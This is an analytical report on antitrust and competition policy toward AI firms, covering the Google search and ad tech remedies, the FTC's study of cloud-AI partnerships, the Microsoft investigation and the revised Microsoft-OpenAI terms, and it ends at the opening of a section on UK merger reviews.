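The plaintiffs (the Justice Department and most of the states) wanted Google to sell Chrome immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that their proposal would also have required Google to sell Android, its phone operating system, if competition had not recovered five years after the judgment. The plaintiffs also wanted to end nearly all payments for search defaults and to make Google share data with its rivals. Google offered to give up exclusive contracts for three years and argued that the court could do little more.

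In November 2024, the plaintiffs proposed that Google sell its holdings in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Of their requests, this would have done the most to separate AI firms from Google. Anthropic objected that it needed Google's money to compete. In March 2025, before the hearing began, the plaintiffs withdrew the demand, saying it might have unintended consequences in a changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, describes advance notice as a way to screen Google's investments in young AI companies, so that Google could not use them to extend its search monopoly.

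Mehta also refused the notice requirement because it was unrelated to the conduct he had found illegal. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether Google may own part of a rival lab. It did show that asking a court to order a sale can be awkward, since the company that the sale was meant to free from Google's influence argued against it.

| Plaintiffs' request | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
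| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| Sale of Android if other remedies failed | Refused |
| End to payments for defaults | Refused, but Google may not pay for exclusivity or tie payments to terms longer than a year |
| Advance notice of AI investments | Refused |
| Sharing of search index, user data and ads data | Granted in part, without the ads data |
| Licences for rivals to show Google's results and text ads | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
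| Screens on which users choose a search engine | Refused |
| Right for publishers to keep their pages out of AI training | Refused |
| Ban on Google favouring its own products | Refused |
| Judgment of up to ten years | Six years |

Mehta refused the choice screens because he thought courts should avoid dictating product design and saw no proof that the screens help competition. In September 2026, by contrast, the UK's competition authority proposed a choice screen for Google that would be open to AI assistants (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*).

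### What the order gives AI companies

The ban on exclusive contracts covers Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may not require phone makers to install any of them to get the Play Store, Android's main app store. It may not tie payment for one app to the placement of another, or stop a partner from also carrying a rival search engine, browser or AI product. Samsung, for example, could accept payment from Google for search and still put ChatGPT on the home screen.

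Google accepted most of this. It had already rewritten some contracts, and a few weeks before the hearing it told three Android partners they could install rival assistants. The data-sharing order was more contentious. It matters for AI because of how chatbots answer questions about recent events.

A language model is trained on text collected up to some date, and retraining it takes weeks or months, so training alone can't keep it current with the news. Developers solve this with grounding, in which the chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, sends it to a search engine and writes an answer from the results. A chatbot therefore needs access to a good search engine. OpenAI asked Google to provide one, and Google declined. OpenAI had trouble with the quality of other suppliers and set out to build its own index of the web.

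Google sells grounding to some outside companies through its cloud business. But these customers get only information taken from the search results, not the ranked results themselves, and they cannot buy some parts of Google's database of facts that the Gemini app can use. Google says it imposes these limits to protect its intellectual property, but they are a mild form of foreclosure whatever the motive.

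Under Mehta's order, Google must give "qualified competitors" part of its search index, the database of web pages from which it draws results. It must also give them data on users' behaviour, such as which links they click and how long they hover over them. Competitors pay only the marginal cost of the data, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025). Google must also supply them with finished search results and text ads under five-year licences. The Congressional Research Service notes that a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, which gives it a reason to build its own search engine.

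The plaintiffs' draft defined a competitor as a company that offers, or might offer, a search engine or search ads. Mehta worried that this might leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, so he added makers of generative AI products. To qualify, a company must still have a plan to compete in or with the search market, meet data-security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. A technical committee of specialists in software, AI and privacy advises the plaintiffs on which companies qualify.

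The history of the Bell System suggests that AI companies that reach people through their own apps might benefit most. They resemble the instrument makers who gained from Bell's free patents, since better search data would improve a product that people already use. A conventional search engine also needs a place on the iPhone, and Google can still pay for that place, so it is more like the makers of telephone equipment, who gained almost nothing from the patents.

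There are reasonable objections to forced sharing. Rivals that can buy Google's results may put less effort into their own, and Google may invest less in data it has to share. The 40% cap and the exclusion of ads data reduce both problems but don't remove them. Click records also reveal a good deal about users, so each new recipient adds a privacy risk.

### Why Mehta refused a break-up

Mehta's reasoning starts from the 2001 appeals court ruling that threw out the Microsoft break-up. To prove a violation, the government had to show only that Microsoft's conduct appeared capable of helping to maintain its monopoly, a standard the appeals court called "rather edentulous" (toothless). For a break-up, the court required a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly power.

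Google argued that this meant proof that it would have lost its monopoly without the contracts, and that the plaintiffs needed such proof for any remedy beyond a ban on the contracts. Mehta disagreed, writing that judges cannot chart the path that innovation would have taken. Such proof would require working out how Google and its rivals would have developed over more than ten years without the contracts, and Google's own economist testified that nobody could specify that world precisely.

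He instead used a sliding scale, under which a more drastic remedy requires stronger evidence that the illegal conduct produced the monopoly. The evidence was strong enough for data sharing but not for a sale of Chrome, because Google had also kept its position by lawful means such as a better product, steady innovation and a well-known brand.

Mehta found that illegal contracts gave Google more queries, which made its search engine better, yet he counted the engine's quality among the lawful reasons for Google's success. Google surely achieved part of that quality lawfully, since it overtook AltaVista and Lycos long before it could pay Apple billions. But nobody can say how large that part is, and Google benefited from this uncertainty, which it had caused.

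According to the Congressional Research Service, Mehta gave three other reasons for refusing to order a sale of Chrome. First, the plaintiffs had not shown that milder remedies would fail. Second, a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because Chrome relies on Google's engineers and computer systems. Third, a sale would go beyond the violation, because most Chrome users live outside the United States and the illegal contracts had not closed Chrome to rivals.

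Google owns Chrome, so it never needed a contract to make its search engine the default there. It had to pay Apple for the same position in Safari, and those payments were illegal. A company that buys a distribution channel can therefore gain an advantage that it may not legally get through an exclusive contract, and a judge who later finds the contracts illegal may still let the company keep the channel. The same reasoning would protect a cloud company that built or bought an AI lab, unless the purchase itself broke merger law.

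Opinion on the refusal divided along familiar lines. Eleven former antitrust officials from both parties had urged caution about divestiture in a brief to the court, according to Hughes Hubbard, where one of them works. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) concludes that Mehta was right not to order a break-up. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that opposes breaking up large companies, welcomed the ruling as a sign, later borne out, that judges would be unlikely to break up Google's advertising business or Meta either.

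### Did AI make a break-up unnecessary?

Mehta wrote that the "emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." No witness at the 2023 trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing talked mainly about it.

AI had a clearer effect on the ruling about payments than on the decision to let Google keep Chrome. The four grounds for keeping Chrome would mostly have held without AI, although Hughes Hubbard reads the opinion as saying that a fast-changing market made a break-up hard to justify. ProMarket quotes Mehta as finding it "more palatable" to let the payments continue than it had seemed in 2024, because investors were now putting very large sums into companies that might take business from Google.

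His other reason for allowing payments was that a ban might harm the companies receiving them. If Google could not pay, Apple and Samsung would have to either make Google the default for free or accept less money from a weaker rival. Phone prices might rise, and a small browser company such as Mozilla might not survive. Google might keep most of its users and save billions of dollars a year.

But continued payments let a dominant company keep winning default placement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 100 queries through a phone's default search engine, and would take 40 of them back to Google if a rival became the default. Google earns 10 cents a query and the rival earns 6 cents. Losing the default would cost Google 60 × $0.10 = $6, while winning it would earn the rival 60 × $0.06 = $3.60. Google can therefore outbid the rival at every renewal, however short the contract.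 If Google earns more per query partly because of data it gained illegally, it is still profiting from the violation.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies fail to address the conduct at the centre of the case. However, Mehta said he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not substantially recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

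In early 2025, the evidence that AI would bring the competition that Google's default payments prevent looked fairly good. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of US chatbot use in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. Google's estimates for March 2025 gave ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI over 200 million and Gemini about 140 million. Gemini's share was roughly 8% of the total for the six services Google counted. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million daily users by the end of December 2024, the month Apple began building it into its devices. OpenAI had reached that audience without first paying to be the default on any phone.

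Apple's Eddy Cue, testifying for Google, said that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. He thought only companies with new technology, such as OpenAI and Perplexity, could seriously compete to be Safari's default search engine.

Other evidence in Mehta's opinion pointed the opposite way. After Google started putting AI Overviews, short answers written by its own model, above its search results, US queries rose by 1.5% to 2%. No rival had taken market share from Google. People rarely used chatbots to find a particular website or to shop, and Google makes much of its money from shopping searches. It could therefore lose some informational queries to ChatGPT and still have a monopoly on the searches that advertisers pay for.

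Google was also paying to distribute Gemini. Under an agreement running from January 2025 to the end of 2027, Samsung receives fixed monthly payments, a fee for each device and a share of Gemini's revenue. In return, it installs the app and makes Gemini the assistant that opens when a user holds down the side button. Samsung may still install rival assistants and can leave the deal each year. The deal is therefore much less restrictive than the old search contracts, though OpenAI would have to outbid Google to have its own assistant open from the side button.

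Most critics writing since then think Mehta expected too much of AI. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that AI start-ups face many of the same barriers to entry that existed in search, including scale, defaults and access to content. Tech Policy Press adds that Google leads in AI and has already built it into search, so the technology that was supposed to open the market may strengthen Google instead. Montoya (2026) wrote that September, in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, that the opposite of what Mehta expected was happening. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues, by contrast, that innovation had overtaken a slow lawsuit.

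The critics' argument about search is stronger so far. AI answers have become part of Google's results page, so people who read them are still using Google. The argument about AI is less settled. Gemini and ChatGPT have both grown enormously since the hearing, but Gemini's growth alone can't show whether Google is winning users with a better model or with better placement on their phones. A more informative test would compare Gemini's popularity on phones where it is the default and phones where it isn't.

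The order does little to limit one of Google's advantages, its access to publishers' pages. Most publishers need to appear in Google Search, so they have to let Google's software read their pages. Since 2023 Google has offered them a setting, Google-Extended, that is supposed to keep their pages out of AI training while leaving them in search. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field*, argues that the setting gives publishers no real choice in practice, and that Google gets cheaply what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have to compete for. The plaintiffs had asked for a real right to opt out, but Mehta refused because the request was unrelated to the contracts he had found unlawful. If Jing is right, Google's search monopoly is giving it an advantage in AI models through a practice that was not the subject of the lawsuit.

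Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, suggests a less demanding test, under which the remedies could succeed even if Google remained the leader. This test is reasonable for data sharing, which might make ChatGPT or a small search engine noticeably better even if Google stayed large. It is less reassuring for defaults, because a rival gains very little by coming second.

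### The appeals

Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025, after issuing another *Memorandum Opinion* to settle disputes over the judgment's wording. Google has complained to him that the plaintiffs are demanding measures that go beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which also decided the Microsoft case. Google wants the court to throw out the finding of monopolisation. It argues that it won by offering a better product, and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the court to uphold the finding and reverse the decision to let the payments continue, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).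 The states argue that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Both sides agree that the case is urgent and jointly asked the appeals court for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had therefore not heard argument as of December 5, 2026. If Google wins on liability, the data-sharing order and the limits on Gemini contracts will be overturned along with the rest of the judgment.

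### The advertising case: a closer fit, and the same answer

Brinkema's case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers manage their space with an ad server, an exchange auctions it, and advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owns a leading product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool AdWords. In April 2025 Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and exchanges. She also found that it had tied DFP and AdX together, according to the Justice Department's proposed judgment (2025).

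A break-up would have suited this violation far better than a sale of Chrome suited the search contracts. Google had illegally tied AdX and DFP together, but it had not used Chrome, a valuable asset, to break the law. In a brief filed before the remedies trial, the Justice Department called common control of DFP, AdX and AdWords the "root of the evil", a phrase from a Supreme Court judgment.

The plaintiffs asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code that decides the final auction in DFP. If those measures failed, they wanted Google to sell the rest of DFP. She rejected all three requests in a two-page order on September 2, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The court released her full opinion two weeks later.

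She ordered Google to untie the products instead. Publishers who use DFP will no longer need AdX to reach the advertisers on AdWords. DFP must work as well with rival exchanges as with AdX and give them the same real-time data. AdWords may not steer bids towards Google's own exchange unless this serves the advertiser's goals. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years; the plaintiffs had wanted fifteen. Montoya, who sets out these terms, notes that most were uncontroversial, since Google had proposed some of them itself. Montoya also notes that DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, is exempt from the duties to share data and work with rivals.

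Much of the argument was about whether anyone could separate AdX from Google. The Justice Department argued that Google could sell it on a reasonable timetable without making it much worse, while Google called the plan technically unworkable. According to Montoya, Brinkema thought a separation was too complex and believed that rules on data and compatibility would achieve the same result. She also faulted the plaintiffs for not having found a buyer. Companies had testified that they were interested, but they could not commit before inspecting the business.

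Requiring a buyer seems too strict, because few companies will promise to buy something that a court may never put up for sale. It is fairer to require a workable plan, because a judge ordering engineers to split a system in two needs to know where to split it. The system's owner will always know more about that than the government does, as the Defense Department's reliance on AT&T in 1981 showed.

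AI also counted against a sale in this case, even though it had changed advertising less than it had changed search. Montoya reports that Brinkema thought AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web. This is a weak argument against a sale. If AI shrinks the market for these ads, Google's exchange may matter less to the economy, but the remaining publishers will depend on it just as much as before.

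Her argument about time is stronger. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that at closing arguments she said conduct remedies could go ahead during an appeal, while a divestiture probably could not. Her ruling made a similar point, according to the advertising trade publication AdExchanger. Conduct rules that start soon may help publishers more than a break-up several years later, especially if AI is changing how people find websites. But almost any company will appeal against a break-up, so the same argument would count against nearly every break-up. AT&T's avoided this problem because the company agreed to it.

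The Justice Department praised the ruling but left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google is appealing, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*, a report on publishers who are suing it separately.

Sandeep Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, criticizes two judges for finding that Google had broken the law and then letting it keep the means it had used. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and supported the government in both cases. The institute's director, Barry Lynn, discussed the rulings with Kshirsagar in an interview that Hendrix (2026) published as *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* The claim in that title fits the rulings on advertising and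 search payments better than the ruling on Chrome.

US enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third case was against Meta, which a judge cleared of monopolisation in November 2025. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Separating a cloud company from its AI lab under the same law would require proving a monopoly in some market, illegal conduct that maintained it and a strong link between that conduct and the lab. Enforcers would also have to convince the judge that the separation was technically workable. The search case took almost five years from complaint to remedy, and ChatGPT did not exist when it began. These difficulties and delays explain much of the appeal of new laws that would ban such combinations outright.

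## The FTC's study of cloud-AI partnerships

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. In the Google case, the government had to make such an accusation before it could ask a court for anything. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business, their management and their relations with other companies, even if it doesn't suspect them of a violation. In 2021, for example, the FTC published a study, based on such answers, of 616 acquisitions that five large technology companies were not required to report.

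In January 2024 the FTC used this power to study cloud-AI partnerships, deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that in turn buys its computing or sells through it. It sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave them 45 days to respond, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). The companies had to provide their contracts, their reasons for the deals, their internal analyses of competition and anything they had told other governments about the partnerships.

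FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on January 17, 2025, three days before a new administration took office. The report covers three partnerships. According to the public figures it cites, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Staff did not assess whether any of the five companies had broken the law, and they issued no orders. To change a contract, the FTC would have had to open an investigation and then win a case or negotiate a settlement.

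The report is valuable because staff had read contracts and internal documents that outsiders had not. But the FTC has to protect trade secrets, so staff blacked out many passages and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership included a given term. Readers therefore can't always tell whether a term was standard or obtained by only one company.

### What the contracts gave the cloud companies

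All three cloud companies received a financial interest in their partner's success. Amazon and Google had non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Multiple partnerships also included revenue sharing. According to press reports that staff cite, the cloud companies received a share of the developers' revenue from their own APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. Some internal documents discussed the possibility that a cloud company would eventually buy its partner, though some of the companies were less interested.

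Rights of consultation and control varied more. At least one contract required the developer to give its cloud partner advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff noted that the companies differed in how much they used such rights, and that some gave little influence over a developer's daily work.

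Some terms restricted where a developer could buy computing or sell its models. Microsoft had been OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider" since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own API before releasing it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version there. Such a developer cannot use its best model to persuade business customers to leave the cloud company and buy directly.

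The cloud companies also learned a great deal about their partners' businesses. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. At least one had access to the text its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on it. One document likened a partnership to a crystal ball that showed what AI infrastructure would need years ahead, which would help a cloud company decide where to build data centres and what to put in them.

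Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were especially broad. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models therefore did not depend entirely on OpenAI's survival.

### Following one dollar

The contracts also required developers to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud. Anthropic agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, which matched Amazon's first $4 billion of investment. It committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested.

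Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company pays a lab $1 for new shares, and the lab must spend 80 cents of it on the company's computing. Providing that computing costs the cloud company 50 cents in chips, electricity and staff. The lab ends up with 80 cents' worth of computing and 20 cents in cash. The cloud company gets the shares and records 80 cents of revenue and 30 cents of profit. If its machines would otherwise have stood idle, the shares cost it a net 70 cents, while a pension fund would have had to pay the full dollar.

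A revenue share returns more of the money to the cloud company. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If the lab in the example has the same terms and uses its computing to earn $1 from customers, the cloud company receives another 20 cents. It has then received its whole dollar back, has spent 50 cents running the machines, and still owns the shares.

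But computing has mostly been scarce. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that demand for AI computing exceeded their supply. If another customer would have paid 80 cents for the same machines, the cloud company gives up that sale, and the shares cost it the full dollar before any revenue share. The shares were therefore probably less of a bargain than the circular payments suggest.

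The arrangement still gave the cloud companies a protection against losses that ordinary investors don't have. One company wrote internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, although one of the cloud companies had said publicly that different teams negotiated them. One cloud company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance of a large spending commitment.

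The circle has since become harder to trace. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, much more than the total it had invested by October 2024. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that June. So OpenAI probably now pays Microsoft mostly with money from customers and other investors. Amazon is one of those investors, so it may be helping to pay for computing from its largest cloud rival.

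### The three concerns

FTC staff's first concern was that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to obtain computing and skilled workers. A cloud company that owns part of one lab has a reason to give that lab's rivals worse service, as in the foreclosure example at the start. The documents contain good evidence of a shortage. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed bursts of computing but couldn't sign long contracts. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and it mentions "hoarding behavior". Some developers waited months for access.

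None of this proves that a cloud company turned anyone away to protect its investment. A supplier with too few chips would favour large customers on long contracts even if it owned no shares in them. The evidence about staff is weaker still, because it includes deals outside the partnerships under study, in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the leaders of the start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept.

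The second concern was that developers would find it expensive to change clouds. Some of the obstacles are contractual, such as spending commitments and exclusivity. Others are technical and can take a long time to overcome. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and a change to its public code suggests that it was still moving them 17 months later. Changing clouds can also mean changing chips, because Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU were available only through their owners' clouds. Programmers then have to rewrite any software that works directly with the chip. The evidence for this concern is fairly strong, although a developer could have more than one cloud partner, as Anthropic already did with Amazon and Google.

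The third concern was that cloud companies could use what they learned from their partners to compete with them. All three were developing their own models. One cloud company noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and another document described a risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The cloud companies also got information from their marketplaces. At least one compared how often customers used its own models and those of other developers, and used the results in its business decisions. Azure's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in May 2024, so Microsoft could learn about many developers in which it had no stake.

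According to another document, executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to spend money on generative AI twice, given how much they had invested in their partner. If an investment leads a cloud company to cancel its own model, the market loses a possible competitor even if everyone gets fair access to computing. FTC staff mentioned this when describing the contracts but did not include it among their three concerns.

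### What the partners say they gain

The developers received computing that few other companies could have supplied. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI in 2020, and some partnerships included discounts much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. According to its internal documents, at least one of the five companies believed that only a few developers could advance beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough computing to do so.

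The developers also got engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. In exchange, the developers' engineers helped to design chips, and one participant said this help improved the chips' performance for the money. The FTC did not test these claims, but some are easy to believe. Without the partnerships' money and computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to sell themselves to a larger company or stop competing with Google's models. A ban on such partnerships in 2019, even if it prevented foreclosure, could have left fewer labs in the market.

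That benefit doesn't justify every term of the partnerships. Microsoft could have supplied a supercomputer without a seat in OpenAI's boardroom, and a cloud company can supply engineers without training its own models on its partner's output. An antitrust authority could try to prohibit particular terms while preserving the investment, though the cloud companies might then offer less money or charge more for computing.

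### Why the commissioners disagreed

All five commissioners voted to publish the report. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that it showed how partnerships can make it hard to change suppliers, leave start-ups without essential inputs and expose confidential information. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the contract terms but dissented from the part on competition concerns.

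Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that staff had studied only three partnerships, had done so quickly, and had written that the effect on competition was outside their scope. He advised people to skip the section on concerns or "read it with tremendous skepticism". He also warned that heavy regulation could stifle AI or drive it abroad. He still wanted the FTC to stop the big technology companies from controlling the AI developers that could threaten them, because he thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to those companies' dominance.

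Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these objections and suggested also studying whether contracts between cloud companies and developers include terms that restrict speech in consumer products.

Ferguson's objection is strongest against the concern about access to computing. The FTC had sent no orders to start-ups waiting for chips or to cloud companies without a partner lab, so it couldn't know how the partnerships affected them. His objection is less persuasive on sensitive information, because the contracts and internal documents show that cloud companies received it, and no market forecast is needed to establish that. Staff would have needed more evidence to show that sharing the information had harmed anyone.

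### The investigation of Microsoft

The FTC had already opened a separate antitrust investigation into Microsoft that could lead to a lawsuit. The broad inquiry began in late 2024, after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that staff were still working on the case in March 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman in January.

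The FTC's first demand to Microsoft covered information going back to 2016, including the cost of training models. About a third of the questions concerned AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). These questions reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. The remark about spending twice suggests the same loss of competition, although the redactions hide which company's executives made it.

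In early 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Most of the questions were about software licences, because the FTC wants to know whether Microsoft makes it harder or more expensive to run Windows, Office and other products on rival clouds. It also asked about Microsoft's bundling of AI and security software with Windows and Office. Microsoft has said that some products work differently on other clouds for technical reasons, and it has loosened some of its licensing rules, particularly for smaller European cloud companies.

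A case about licences would resemble the Justice Department's 1990s case against Microsoft over its use of Windows to promote its web browser. The FTC would probably find this easier to argue than a case against the OpenAI stake, because it could point to an established product and ask whether Microsoft was using it to win customers in another market. But the natural remedy, an order to license the software on fair terms, could help rival clouds considerably while leaving Microsoft's ties to OpenAI untouched.

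Business customers were still asking for action in October 2026. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* on a survey in which US technology managers said they chose Azure mainly to avoid extra fees. As of December 5, 2026, the FTC had not announced a complaint, a settlement, or the closing of the investigation.

### Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite their deal

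While the investigation continued, Microsoft and OpenAI changed many of the terms that staff had described. In January 2025, a few days after the report came out, they replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could then use another cloud provider if Microsoft declined to match that provider's offer.

Microsoft and OpenAI made larger changes in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the reorganisation and received a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most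 kinds of work, alone or with other partners. This removed one contractual obstacle to competition between the two companies.

Several contract terms still depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would both end once a panel of independent experts confirmed that it had. The companies therefore had a strong financial reason to argue about what counts as AGI, which nobody can define precisely.

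In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to end their exclusivity (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, notes that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI.

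| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft loses first refusal; OpenAI to buy $250 billion more from Azure | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Sale of OpenAI's products | API products only on Azure until AGI; others on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
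| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue until AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of revenue | None |

Amazon soon benefited, completing its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Insider Monkey. OpenAI thus gained another large shareholder that was also a large supplier and distributor.

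### Did bargaining do the work of a remedy?

Within fifteen months of the FTC publishing its report, Microsoft had lost its exclusive rights. No court had ordered this, and it took much less time than the search case against Google. OpenAI had considerable leverage because it was growing faster than Microsoft could build data centres and probably accounted for most of Microsoft's AI revenue.

Regulators may also have helped bring about the new terms. Microsoft gave up its place on OpenAI's board while several authorities were examining the partnership, and the FTC's investigation was open throughout the later negotiations. British officials had also considered whether the cloud companies' deals with AI developers counted as mergers. Nobody outside the companies can say how much this scrutiny influenced the new terms, but they do not prove that regulators were unnecessary.

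Using several cloud providers protects a large lab. A cloud owner gains little by refusing service to a lab that can serve its customers from another cloud, and the lab can ask several providers to compete for its next contract.

Anthropic has less freedom once it has signed a cloud contract. Its known commitments to Amazon and Google have grown from at least $7 billion when the FTC reported to at least $231 billion now. Its revenue has also grown enormously, so the burden may not be heavier. But if sales fell short, Anthropic would still owe each cloud provider its minimum payments, even if it moved its work to another.

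Selling a lab's models through more clouds also gives more companies access to sensitive information, because each cloud can learn something about which customers use the models and for what. Amazon now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and so do Microsoft and Nvidia. When Microsoft backed only OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, each investor wanted its own lab to win. An investor in both has less to gain when one takes customers from the other. But Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own models, so they still have a reason to compete with both labs.

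For the largest labs, the new deals have probably replaced one heavy dependence with several lighter ones. This eases the concern about changing clouds without the risk that a forced sale would cut off their funding. Smaller developers have gained much less. Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated over terms that hurt one of them, and neither had a reason to bargain for a start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month and can't promise to buy more.

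## The UK's reviews of AI partnerships and cloud providers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could in principle have undone the cloud-AI partnerships, which the FTC could only describe. The CMA can order remedies, including a sale of shares, when a partnership counts as a merger and harms competition. Between May 2024 and March 2025, it decided five cases in which Microsoft, Amazon or Google had formed ties with an AI developer. It ordered no remedies in any of them, and in four it concluded that it had no power to intervene.

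### When a partnership counts as a merger

The Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA review a deal only if the deal has created a "relevant merger situation". Two businesses must have "ceased to be distinct", meaning they have come under common ownership or control. The deal must also pass a size test, and the CMA must normally act within four months of the deal closing or the main facts becoming public, whichever is later.

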